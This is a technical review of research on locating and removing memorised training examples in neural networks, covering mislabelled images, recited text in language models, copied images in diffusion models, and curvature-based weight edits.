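The gradient of the loss determines the direction and size of the change that training makes to each weight. Maini and colleagues computed it separately for the mislabelled and the correctly labelled images. In each layer, the 10% of images with wrong labels contributed about as much to the gradient as the other 90%, and the two groups' gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions. We would not expect the contributions to be so similar in the last layers if those layers did the memorising.

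Rewinding tests what a layer does in the finished network. The researchers replaced one layer's weights with the weights it had earlier in training and left the other layers unchanged. During the first 30 passes through the data, the networks reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. If the last layers had stored those labels afterwards, rewinding these layers to an earlier point should have erased the labels, but it had little effect. The layers that did matter differed between the three network designs, and they also mattered for correctly labelled images.

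In a retraining test, the researchers reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others, and trained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last ones, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The other layers must therefore have contained everything needed to reproduce those labels. If the wrong labels had been lost, that would be weak evidence that the reset layer had stored them, because retraining might just have reached a different solution. In one case on MNIST, for example, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% during retraining and then fell below 10%.

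Retraining one layer at a time can miss a memory that two layers each store a copy of, because both layers would look unnecessary. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, avoided this by changing up to 12 neighbouring layers at once. They fine-tuned four 12-layer language models on 12 text classification tasks, with wrong labels on 15% of the examples. They also tried swapping layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

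The methods were first tested on models that had been forced to memorise in two chosen layers. Retraining and swapping layers identified those two almost every time. The layer that a gradient method ranked highest was one of the right two in just over 60% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing. On one model, Pythia, the gradient method barely beat guessing. Probes trained to tell mislabelled examples from the rest also scored just over 60%. Gradients alone are therefore weak evidence about where a memory is. The test was easier for retraining and swapping, though, because the planted memory filled whole layers and these methods replace whole layers.

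In normally fine-tuned models, changing any single layer usually made the model lose less than 15% of the wrong labels it had memorised. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in most detail, they had to change 7 to 10 layers to remove all the wrong labels. Early layers generally mattered most, especially for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but later layers had a larger role in sorting questions by topic. The tasks ranked similarly in all four models, so the differences between tasks are probably not an accident of one model. Models tended to memorise wrong labels in later layers on tasks where they did better on new examples.

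Dankers and Titov explain this by following the mislabelled examples through the layers. In each layer, they computed the average vector of the example's true class and that of its assigned class, then measured how far the example had moved from the first to the second. Each layer moved the examples a little further. Replacing early layers works well because it stops this movement before it has gone far. No single layer holds the wrong label, and replacing a layer can have a large effect even if that layer stores no more than its neighbours.

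### Removing neurons until one answer flips

A memory that is spread over many layers could still depend on only a few neurons in each. To find them, Maini and colleagues removed neurons one at a time until the network changed its answer for a chosen image. (In convolutional layers, they removed whole channels, each of which applies one filter across the image.) At each step they used gradients to choose the neuron whose removal would most increase

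$$\ell(x_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(x_j, y_j)$$

This is the loss on the chosen image minus the average loss over all n training images, so the search favours neurons needed to classify the chosen image but not the others. The search averaged the network's predictions over several copies of the image with random noise added, because it could otherwise have exploited the tiny, meaningless changes that often fool image classifiers.

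In a network trained on CIFAR-10, changing the prediction for a mislabelled image required removing 5.1 neurons on average, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled image. Removing the neurons for a mislabelled image also reduced accuracy on the rest of the training set by less. The neurons for mislabelled images were scattered over several layers, mostly the same layers as the neurons for correctly labelled images.

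Maini and colleagues conclude that a handful of neurons is responsible for each memorised label. But the count could also be low because memorised labels are easy to overturn. When the network labels a frog "truck", its general features still favour "frog", so "truck" may win by such a narrow margin that removing a few neurons reverses the result. For a correctly labelled frog, those features support the label. The count would then measure how easily an answer can be changed, and many more neurons may be involved in storing it. The count is still useful for finding memorised examples. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image, it identifies the mislabelled one 89% of the time, which is similar to older methods based on how early a network learns an image (87%) or how soon it forgets it (93%).

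Mislabelled images are an extreme case, so Maini and colleagues repeated the layer tests on correctly labelled but unusual images, which a network tends to get wrong if they are left out of training. These memories also seemed to be spread over the layers. When they retrained any one layer without the unusual images, the network still classified them all correctly. This is weaker evidence than the same result for wrong labels, because the unusual images have correct labels, which the retrained layer may have helped predict from general features.

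### Giving each example its own neurons

Memorised examples are hard to find partly because ordinary training can store them anywhere in the network. Maini and colleagues changed the training so that they would know where to look. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps a fixed share of the neurons in each layer active for every image. It assigns each image a small set of the remaining neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the neurons assigned to images, leaving only the shared ones.

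| Images | Wrong labels reproduced, before → after | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

The 3.1% for CIFAR-10 is close to what a network with no memory of the wrong labels would score. The network is 82.7% accurate on new images, so it gets 17.3% wrong. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.9% of its answers will match the assigned wrong label by chance. A network with ordinary dropout and a network with the same share of its weights left both still reproduced more than 99% of the wrong labels, so using fewer neurons isn't enough to prevent this.

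The correctly labelled images that the network lost were mostly ambiguous or unusual, or had labels that were already wrong in the original collection. We would expect a network to memorise such images. The separation was incomplete, though, because accuracy remained 8 percentage points higher on correctly labelled training images than on new ones. The shared neurons presumably still held some information specific to the training images. Making the shared part larger preserved more of the correctly labelled images, but it also preserved more of the wrong labels.

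Example-tied dropout shows that a network can keep its memories apart from its general features. It doesn't show that a normally trained network does.

### Passages that language models recite

Language models memorise passages of text, so researchers look for the neurons whose removal stops a model from reproducing one. Testing neurons one by one is slow in a large model, so researchers often learn a mask instead, a technique borrowed from methods for shrinking networks. The mask gives each neuron or weight a multiplier between 0 and 1, and training adjusts only these multipliers. A penalty can push as many multipliers as possible to zero while the model still reproduces the passage, which leaves a set of neurons or weights that is sufficient for recall. Training can instead look for the fewest multipliers to set to zero before recall fails, which finds a set that is necessary for recall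 and may differ from the first.

Chang and colleagues (2024) built two benchmarks to check such methods. One uses memories the researchers planted in a known place, and the other tests whether removing the located neurons makes a model forget passages it memorised in ordinary training. According to the summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods can find neurons that contribute to a memorised passage, but removing them often damages the memory of other passages too.

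How well such methods work also depends on what the model memorised. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. They trained other models with strings of random tokens attached to the repeated stories. They located neurons with a pruning method and with integrated gradients, which estimates a component's contribution by adding up gradients as its activation goes from a baseline to its actual value. Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively with little harm to the model, but it struggled to remove the natural stories. Pruning harmed the model more in both cases, and the damage was greater with the natural stories.

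This makes sense because a model that recites a story can use its knowledge of grammar and of how stories go, and needs to store only the rest. It can't do this with a random string. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear network, that training doesn't find the solution that keeps memory and general features apart. Researchers who test a localisation method only on random strings may therefore overestimate how well it works on real text.

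Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by continuing to train Pythia models on text containing planted sequences. The models had to see a sequence many times before they could recite it, and later checkpoints memorised sequences more readily, even those unlike their other training text. Activations spread across the model triggered the recitation and encoded high-level features of the text. Methods meant to erase the sequences often failed under closer testing and made the models worse overall.

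### One attention head and dozens of passages

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (September 2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues studied where memorisation is located in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For each model, they sampled 32 memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, 32 that occurred at most five times, and two control groups of passages the model hadn't memorised.

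They began with how training writes a passage into the weights. Each update changes the loss on a passage by

$$-\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi, u)$$

where u is the step that the update subtracts from the weights, and Φ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the way. The cosine measures how well the update's direction suits the passage. In Pythia-1B, the cosine between a passage and the update caused by that same passage averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for the frequent memorised passages, about 0.25 for the rare ones and 0.18 for the controls. The values were highest in the lower layers, especially in their MLP layers. Updates from other text tended to work against the frequent passages but had little average effect on the rare ones, which may be why a model can retain some passages after seeing them only a few times.

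Eichin and colleagues then zeroed the weights that had contributed most to memorising the sampled passages. In Pythia-1B, zeroing at most about two in every 100,000 weights stopped the model from reciting nearly all of these passages and raised the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1. Most of these weights were in attention layers. In models with up to a billion weights, removing a single attention head in a low layer was enough to stop the recitation.

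This head is more likely to be part of a shared mechanism for recall, as Eichin and colleagues also suggest, than to contain the passages itself. One head is a small part of the model, and the sampled passages have little in common except that the model can recite them. The head may, for example, collect the preceding words that later layers use to identify the passage. Removing it would then stop the recitation wherever the text was stored. The updates that write the passages were most aligned with them in MLP layers, while the weights whose removal stopped the recitation were mostly in attention layers. This also suggests that recall breaks in a different place from where training stores the text.

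The way researchers measure recall can make a shared component look more specific than it is. Exact recitation is fragile because every token has to be right. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time recites 32 in a row 97% of the time. If damage lowers its per-token accuracy to 95%, it succeeds only 19% of the time, yet the same damage might hardly show in the average loss on ordinary text. Eichin and colleagues found that, on their equipment, models failed to recite exactly 10% to 20% of the passages in an existing list of memorised text, though they still got most of the tokens right.

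### Memorised images

The same problem arises in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Different starting noise gives different images for most prompts, but for a memorised prompt the model produces nearly the same training image every time. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched for the neurons responsible for this in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 memorised prompts.

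"Finding NeMo" searched the layers that carry the prompt's text into the image-generating network. For each prompt, the method switched off the neurons whose activity was furthest from its normal range, adding more until the first denoising step varied normally with the starting noise. It then switched neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and kept off only those whose return restored the memorised behaviour. The median number kept off was 4 for prompts that reproduced a training image exactly and 21 for those that reproduced only its general layout. For 28 prompts, only one neuron had to stay off.

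The exact copies had a median similarity of 0.83 to the original training image, on a scale where identical images score 1. Switching off the identified neurons reduced the median to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Image quality on ordinary prompts barely changed even with 750 neurons off. This is good evidence that the identified neurons have a special role in copying.

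One neuron can't contain a detailed picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues say the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out. Some neurons are also involved in copying several images. One is associated with pictures of people and another with podcast covers, and together they account for 17% of the exactly copied prompts. These two look more like detectors for a kind of prompt than lookup entries for single images.

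Researchers disagree about whether such results show that memorised images are stored in a compact part of the model. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reports that different sets of memorised prompts lead to very similar sets of neurons, and concludes that memorisation is confined to such a part. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that pruning doesn't remove the images, at least not without harming image quality in general. Text inputs far apart in the input space can still trigger the same training image, and they can produce quite different activations. Different pruning methods also select different weights for the same image.

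The two sets of findings may be compatible. If unrelated images depend on the same neurons, those neurons probably belong to a shared route into the memories. Blocking that route would stop the usual prompts from working, but an unusual input could still retrieve the image by another route. A researcher who tested only the original prompts would wrongly conclude that the network no longer stored the image.

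### Building the separation into a language model

Ghosal and colleagues tried to make language models store memorised text in separate neurons, which normal training doesn't do. They first split the MLP neurons into two groups and updated one only on repeated passages and the other only on all other text. The model learned more slowly and ended up with a higher loss on new text, because its general neurons couldn't learn from the repeated passages. It also came to depend on the memorising neurons for ordinary text, so removing them did more harm the longer it had trained. The rest of a network may therefore adapt to the neurons that hold memorised text, even when an experimenter knows exactly which neurons those are.

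Their memorization sinks work more like example-tied dropout. All passages train the shared neurons, and each passage also has its own set of extra neurons, which its identifier switches on whenever the passage appears. The researchers expect memories to collect in these extra neurons because they are protected until the passage comes up again, while other text keeps overwriting passage-specific information in the shared neurons.

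They tested this in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on web text with some repeated stories. Under normal training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Removing the sinks closed more than half of this gap, while the loss on new text matched that of normal training. The method also tolerated errors in up to 10% of the identifiers. It only partly succeeded, since the shared neurons still carried some of the memory.

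### Locating a fact and changing it

If a component stores a fact, we might expect editing that component to be the best way to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this in language models using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In causal tracing, a researcher disrupts the input, restores the original activations one layer at a time, and records which restorations bring back the right answer. Earlier work had used causal tracing to locate facts in the middle MLP layers.

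Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not help identify the best MLP layer to edit when replacing a fact with a new one. They could change facts by editing layers far from those where tracing had located the facts. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but knowing which layer was edited predicted success much better.

This doesn't show that tracing is wrong, because the two procedures test different things. Each layer adds to a vector that later layers take as input, so an edit can insert a stronger signal for the new answer without removing the old one. Doshi and colleagues saw something similar when the addition rule overrode wrong labels that were still stored in the network. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can affect the answer, but the memory may still be stored even if the old answer disappears.

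A network can also store a fact where its other circuits don't use it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on new biomedical and academic facts. For example, a model might learn that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the questions that chained two of them.

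Copying the vector for the entity in the question from one layer to another within the same model raised accuracy on those questions to 50.4%. The vector came from the model's own processing of the question, so it added no outside information. This figure is an upper limit because it relies on choosing the most effective layers after trying them all. Still, a fact that a model can recall on request but not use in a chain behaves much like a table entry that the rest of the computation doesn't use. Copying the vector to another layer can make the fact usable without changing how the model stored it.

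### When removal is evidence of a lookup

In most of these experiments, researchers remove a component and observe that recall fails. This shows that recall depends on the component, but recall would also depend on a component that reads the prompt, identifies the topic or keeps activations at a normal size. To show that a component is specialised for memory, researchers need a double dissociation, a standard of evidence from the study of brain injuries. Removing the component should destroy recall but leave rule-based performance intact, and removing some other component should do the reverse.

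Doshi and colleagues met this standard in modular addition by removing the low-scoring and the high-scoring neurons in turn, which showed that the memorised labels weren't simply more fragile than the rule. Example-tied dropout, memorization sinks and the ablations in Pythia meet only the first half of the standard. To meet the second half in a language model, researchers could look for components whose removal stops the model from inflecting invented words or continuing an unfamiliar pattern, but leaves it able to recite passages as before. Such components would be hard to find if Huang, Yang and Potts are right that recitation relies on general language ability.

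A claim about lookup needs a further comparison, between one memorised example and another. In the simplest case, the possible results are:

| Recall of the chosen example | Recall of other examples | Performance on the rule | Likely role of the removed component |
|---|---|---|---|
| lost | intact | intact | specific to that example |
| lost | lost | intact | shared recall mechanism, or a store for many examples |
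| lost | lost | lost | general processing |
| intact | intact | lost | part of the rule |

The attention head in Pythia fits the second row, and so do the neurons in Chang and colleagues' benchmarks whose removal impaired recall of other passages. Maini and colleagues' search for the neurons that change the network's prediction on one mislabelled image comes closest to the first row. They designed the search to spare other images, but they reported accuracy on the rest of the training set as a whole. Because 90% of that set is correctly labelled, we can't tell from the figure whether the network still gave other mislabelled images their wrong labels. Even a result that fits the first row could come from a component that triggers a memory stored elsewhere.

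Comparisons of this kind often change the conclusion. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied one to circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. They estimated how much each component contributed to each of 1,000 examples of a task, took the top 10% for each example, and kept the components that appeared for at least half the examples. Then they set each task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks. If Δ(A, B) is the accuracy that task A loses when they remove the circuit for task B, the specificity gap is

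$$\Delta(A, A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta(A, B)$$

For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing a different task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of estimating contributions and 5.4 with another. Yet for most tasks, the circuits had passed the usual test of doing more damage when removed than a random set of the same size. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. A researcher who looked at only one task could easily have mistaken these shared components for that task's mechanism.

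Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But the neurons that recurred across a task made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with 78% to 89% for the larger components. A lookup table would produce this pattern, since each example would use its own entries, but so would a bag of heuristics or errors in estimating which neurons matter. The two estimation methods disagreed so much that their circuits for the same task had less in common than the circuits one of the methods found for two different tasks.

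Addition was an exception among the larger components. When Li and Subramani compared its circuit with that of another task and removed only the components that the other task didn't share, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by an average of 25% on the remaining tasks. Those components are more important for addition than for the other tasks, but they could be either looking up sums or computing them, because a table of sums and a general method of adding could both be specific to addition.

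## Separating shared from example-specific weights by loss curvature

Researchers who look for memorised passages by masking neurons need a list of passages that the model recites, and the neurons they find may matter only for that list. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts parts of the weights without such a list. It uses loss curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction, that is, when many weights change at once in fixed proportions.

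Earlier studies had linked memorised examples to high curvature. If a model has stored an example exactly, a small change to certain weights sharply raises the loss on that example. Merullo and colleagues argue that when you average over many examples, the directions they share have higher curvature than those used for memorisation, because each memorised example makes the loss sharp in its own direction. For example, a shared direction with curvature 1 for every example averages 1 however many examples there are. A direction with curvature 50 for one example and 0 for the rest averages 0.5 over 100 examples and 0.005 over 10,000.

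However, a weak feature that all the examples share can have the same average curvature as a strong one that belongs to a single example, because a direction with curvature 0.5 for every example also averages 0.5.

### From curvature to an edit

The Hessian fully describes the curvature of the loss. It is a table of the loss's second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of weights. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore use two approximations.

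The first is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to its weights:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)^\top\right]$$

Here x is an input, y is an answer drawn at random from the model's predictions, and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. The calculation needs input text but no correct answers.

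The second is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which comes from research on faster training. Let a be the activations that enter a weight matrix and g the gradient of the loss at its output. Then

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top], \qquad F \approx G \otimes A$$

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. For the matrix above, A and G together have two million entries instead of a trillion. According to *AI Engram* (2026), K-FAC assumes that the layers are independent of one another and that, within a layer, the activations are independent of the gradients. The second assumption looks doubtful for memorised text, where a particular activation may tend to occur with a particular gradient.

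The edit then has five steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text (about 20 million tokens) and compute A and G for each MLP weight matrix W.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both. Each eigenvector vⱼ of A is a pattern in the incoming activations, and its eigenvalue μⱼ measures how strongly that pattern occurs. Each eigenvector uᵢ of G is a pattern in the output, and its eigenvalue λᵢ measures how much the loss depends on it.
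3. Rewrite W as a table of coefficients Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ, which give the strength with which W turns input pattern j into output pattern i.
4. Score each pair by its approximate curvature, λᵢμⱼ.
5. Keep the pairs with the highest scores until they make up a chosen share of the total, set the other coefficients to zero, and convert the table back into a weight matrix.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for G, and 3 and 1 for A. The four pairs then score 12, 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 20. Keeping 60% of the total leaves only the highest-scoring pair, and keeping at least 75% leaves the top two. The scores don't depend on the coefficients, so the edit removes even a strong connection if it links patterns that are rare or matter little on average.

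Before anything was removed, a test on OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public, compared the directions used by memorised text and other text. At the input to MLP layer 22, memorised passages activated the lower half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly.

### How much recitation the edit removes

Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three weight matrices in each of MLP layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the total curvature. They gave the model 64 tokens of a passage from its training data and counted a success if it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of historical quotations, which they hadn't used to tune any of the methods.

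For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, a supervised method that uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which uses no data and splits a matrix into components ranked by size.

| Edit | Passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
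| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about ordinary text. A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 19 equally likely tokens. All three edits made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

The result on quotations matters most because the curvature edit also affected text that nobody had specified, while BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed text like the passages in its list. But SVD did almost as well, so this comparison is weak evidence that curvature in particular separates memorised text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components of the weight matrices may happen to line up with the main patterns in A, but they didn't test this directly. The advantage of curvature was clearer in the smaller OLMo-2 1B, which still recited 27.7% of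 the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after SVD.

The method also relies partly on labels, because the researchers chose which layers to edit, and how much to keep, by trying many settings on half of the memorised passages. Some of the memory survived the edit. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the edited model matched an average of 13.3 tokens of the original text, up from 6.6. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely.

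### What happens to wrongly labelled images

Unlike a recited passage, a wrongly labelled photograph has a right answer that the model can give instead of the memorised one. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. They edited its first and last MLP layers. After the edit, the model reproduced 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Editing with SVD instead reduced the wrong labels equally, but recovered the true label for only 58.9% of the images.

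The gain in accuracy on new images is better evidence than the fall in recitation, because general damage could stop a model from reciting but wouldn't make it more accurate. The network evidently still had features that favoured the true labels, as in the modular addition networks where the rule and the memorised labels competed. Merullo and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay generally increased the separation between memorised and other images.

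Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, 2026) repeated the test using the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of a small image classifier instead of K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to a standard collection of photographs. When they kept only about the top 45 directions in the first layer, the network was almost as accurate on photographs as before, but it gave the trained label for fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on noise and photographs rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off separated the two.

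In a second experiment, they mislabelled 10% of the photographs instead. When they edited all the layers together, the top directions favoured the true classes over the wrong labels only if they had computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images. The separation failed when they used a sample of the whole training set. This is a problem for using curvature to discover which examples a network has memorised, because the clearest results require leaving those examples out. Merullo and colleagues' sample of ordinary text is probably closer to the correctly labelled sample, since memorised passages should be a small part of it.

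### Counting the examples behind each direction

Bernstein and colleagues also used a measure that addresses the blind spot in the average. If cᵢ is the curvature that example i contributes to a direction, the participation ratio for n examples is

$$\Psi = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i c_i^2}$$

This measure is roughly the share of examples that contribute to a direction's curvature. It is 0.01 for the private direction, which has curvature 50 for one example in 100, and 1 for the direction with curvature 0.5 for all 100. Both directions have the same average curvature.

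In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, photographs dominated the high-curvature directions and noise images contributed mostly to the low-curvature ones. But in the network trained with wrong labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion at every level of curvature, presumably because the network processes both with many of the same features. Removing low-curvature directions can therefore harm memorised labels more than the rule, even when those directions aren't used only for memorised examples.

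The researchers also computed the Fisher matrix for a single image and removed its top directions. After they removed nine directions for a mislabelled image, the network still reproduced 99.8% of the wrong labels in the training set. After they removed nine for a noise image, accuracy across the noise images fell to 75.6%. The directions for a mislabelled image therefore seem fairly specific to it, while the noise images share part of whatever stores them.

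An edit based on average curvature can also discard useful features, as Bernstein and colleagues show with a linear model that they can solve exactly. Its inputs contain r informative features and d random numbers that act like a barcode for each example. Because some training labels are wrong, the model uses the barcodes to fit them. Deleting the barcode weights after training on n examples lowers the error on new examples by the variance of the label noise times

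$$\frac{d}{n - r - d - 1}$$

With d = 100 and n − r = 400, the factor is about 0.33. But in practice the researcher has to find the barcode by looking for low-variance directions. The barcode numbers have a variance of 1, and an informative feature becomes mixed up with them if its variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is 1.5 here. Removing these directions then removes part of that feature too. If few labels are wrong, the model does best when nothing is removed.

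### Memorised tasks

Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether the method works when a network memorises whole tasks. They trained a small transformer on series of inputs x, each followed by its answer w · x, where w is a list of numbers that stays the same within a series. The transformer had to predict the answer for the last input, and could work out w from the earlier pairs. When the training data used only a few different values of w, the transformer first learned to handle new values and later memorised those few, much like the transformers that switched from generalising to memorising Markov chains.

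Removing low-curvature directions from the middle MLP layer improved predictions for new w and worsened them for memorised w. The improvement recovered about half of the performance the transformer had lost since its best point earlier in training. The same edit to the adjacent attention layer worsened predictions for both new and memorised w. The transformer therefore still had a general procedure, and something in that MLP layer was interfering with it.

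### From logical reasoning to arithmetic

Language models do many things that are neither recitation nor the application of a general rule. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited OLMo-2 7B on a range of tasks and compared its accuracy with that of the original:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
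| Questions about facts, from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Memorised passages and quotations | 3–16% |

The edit could damage a model's arithmetic while leaving its reasoning intact. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and correctly found that the three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, while accuracy on true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. In a collection of harder exam questions, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics and stayed at about 26% in computer science.

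The BalancedSubnet results suggest that the curvature edit's effect on arithmetic isn't just general damage to the model, which could hurt arithmetic before other abilities because one wrong digit spoils an answer. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but it reduced accuracy on multi-step arithmetic only to 27.2%. General damage may explain much of the loss in object counting, where accuracy fell from 62.4% to 39.6% with the curvature edit and to 45.6% with BalancedSubnet.

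### Rare use and lookup

The directions used for arithmetic have low curvature, which might suggest that the model looks up the answers. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether it has memorised arithmetic problems or uses narrow directions to calculate precisely. They mention both the bag of heuristics and the helix as possibilities.

Their method can't distinguish between these because it averages curvature over ordinary text, where sums are rare. Suppose one token in 1,000 requires addition, and a direction that a general adder needs has curvature 50 on those tokens and 0 on the rest. Its average curvature is 0.05, compared with 1 for a shared direction. The edit would remove it, even though it helps with every sum.

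Lookup entries can also survive if the model uses them often. After the edit, accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, but accuracy on countries' largest cities changed little. The model has to store both kinds of fact, but a ranking based on an earlier OLMo model places largest cities among the relations that occur most often in text. The edited model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution word for word, but when it continued the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it moved Privet Drive to London. Low average curvature is therefore evidence that the model seldom uses a direction, which may or may not be a lookup entry.

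A better test would compute A and G from sums alone. In a sample of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a lookup entry for 36 + 59 would apply to one sum, an entry for last digits 6 and 9, in either order, would apply to 2% of them, and a general adder would apply to them all. Researchers could then use the participation ratio to place each direction on the scale from lookup to algorithm. They could also remove the directions used for few sums and check whether the model still adds pairs that weren't in the sample.

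Sorting sums by how often they occur in training text, as Merullo and colleagues did for facts, would also help. If the model stores sums separately, common ones should survive the edit better than rare ones of the same difficulty.

### Local learning coefficients

The local learning coefficient measures the complexity of a network, or of one component, from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within t of the trained network's loss. The coefficient is

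$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

The local learning coefficient is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the allowed gap above the trained loss is halved. If the loss rises as cw² when a single weight moves by w, the coefficient is ½, whatever the value of c. It is ¼ if the loss rises as w⁴, and 0 if the weight has no effect on the loss.

The coefficient therefore depends on how many directions matter and hardly at all on how sharply the loss curves along each one. A component that stores many separate answers should have a high coefficient because each answer needs its own directions. This is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' finding that each of those directions has low average curvature.

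Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the coefficient for each of the 16 attention heads in a small language model, holding the other weights fixed. In the second layer, heads with low values tended to follow simple algorithms, such as matching brackets or acting as induction heads. Heads with high values had memorised more of the common word sequences in the training text. The researchers counted these sequences by ablating each head and examining the 1,000 predictions that worsened most.

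The storage argument for lookup tables predicts this, but a complicated algorithm could also have a high coefficient. The values also depend on the data. When Wang and colleagues measured the loss on computer code, the induction heads, which copy earlier text, had higher values than the heads that store word sequences, presumably because code often repeats names and syntax. The estimates assume that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is hard to check. The researchers trust the order of the values more than the values themselves, and say they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently without following the estimates through training.

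The learning coefficient is hard to interpret even on modular addition. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a report on a hackathon project, describes estimates that change when a network moves from memorising to generalising. A commenter objected that the falling training loss could explain the change just as well.

### Curvature with respect to the image

Curvature can also describe how the loss responds to changes in the input, with the weights held fixed. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this while training diffusion models on small sets of photographs. They wanted to detect, without generating thousands of images, when a model starts copying its training images.

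In models trained on faces, the average curvature was similar for training and held-out images until copying began to accelerate, when the two averages separated. The separation came early with 128 training faces, but only after about 100,000 training steps with 10,240. In models trained on a more varied set of photographs, the loss on held-out images kept falling throughout, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected the copying. Sule and colleagues propose stopping training when the gap between the two curvatures peaks, but they acknowledge that the models were already memorising heavily by then.

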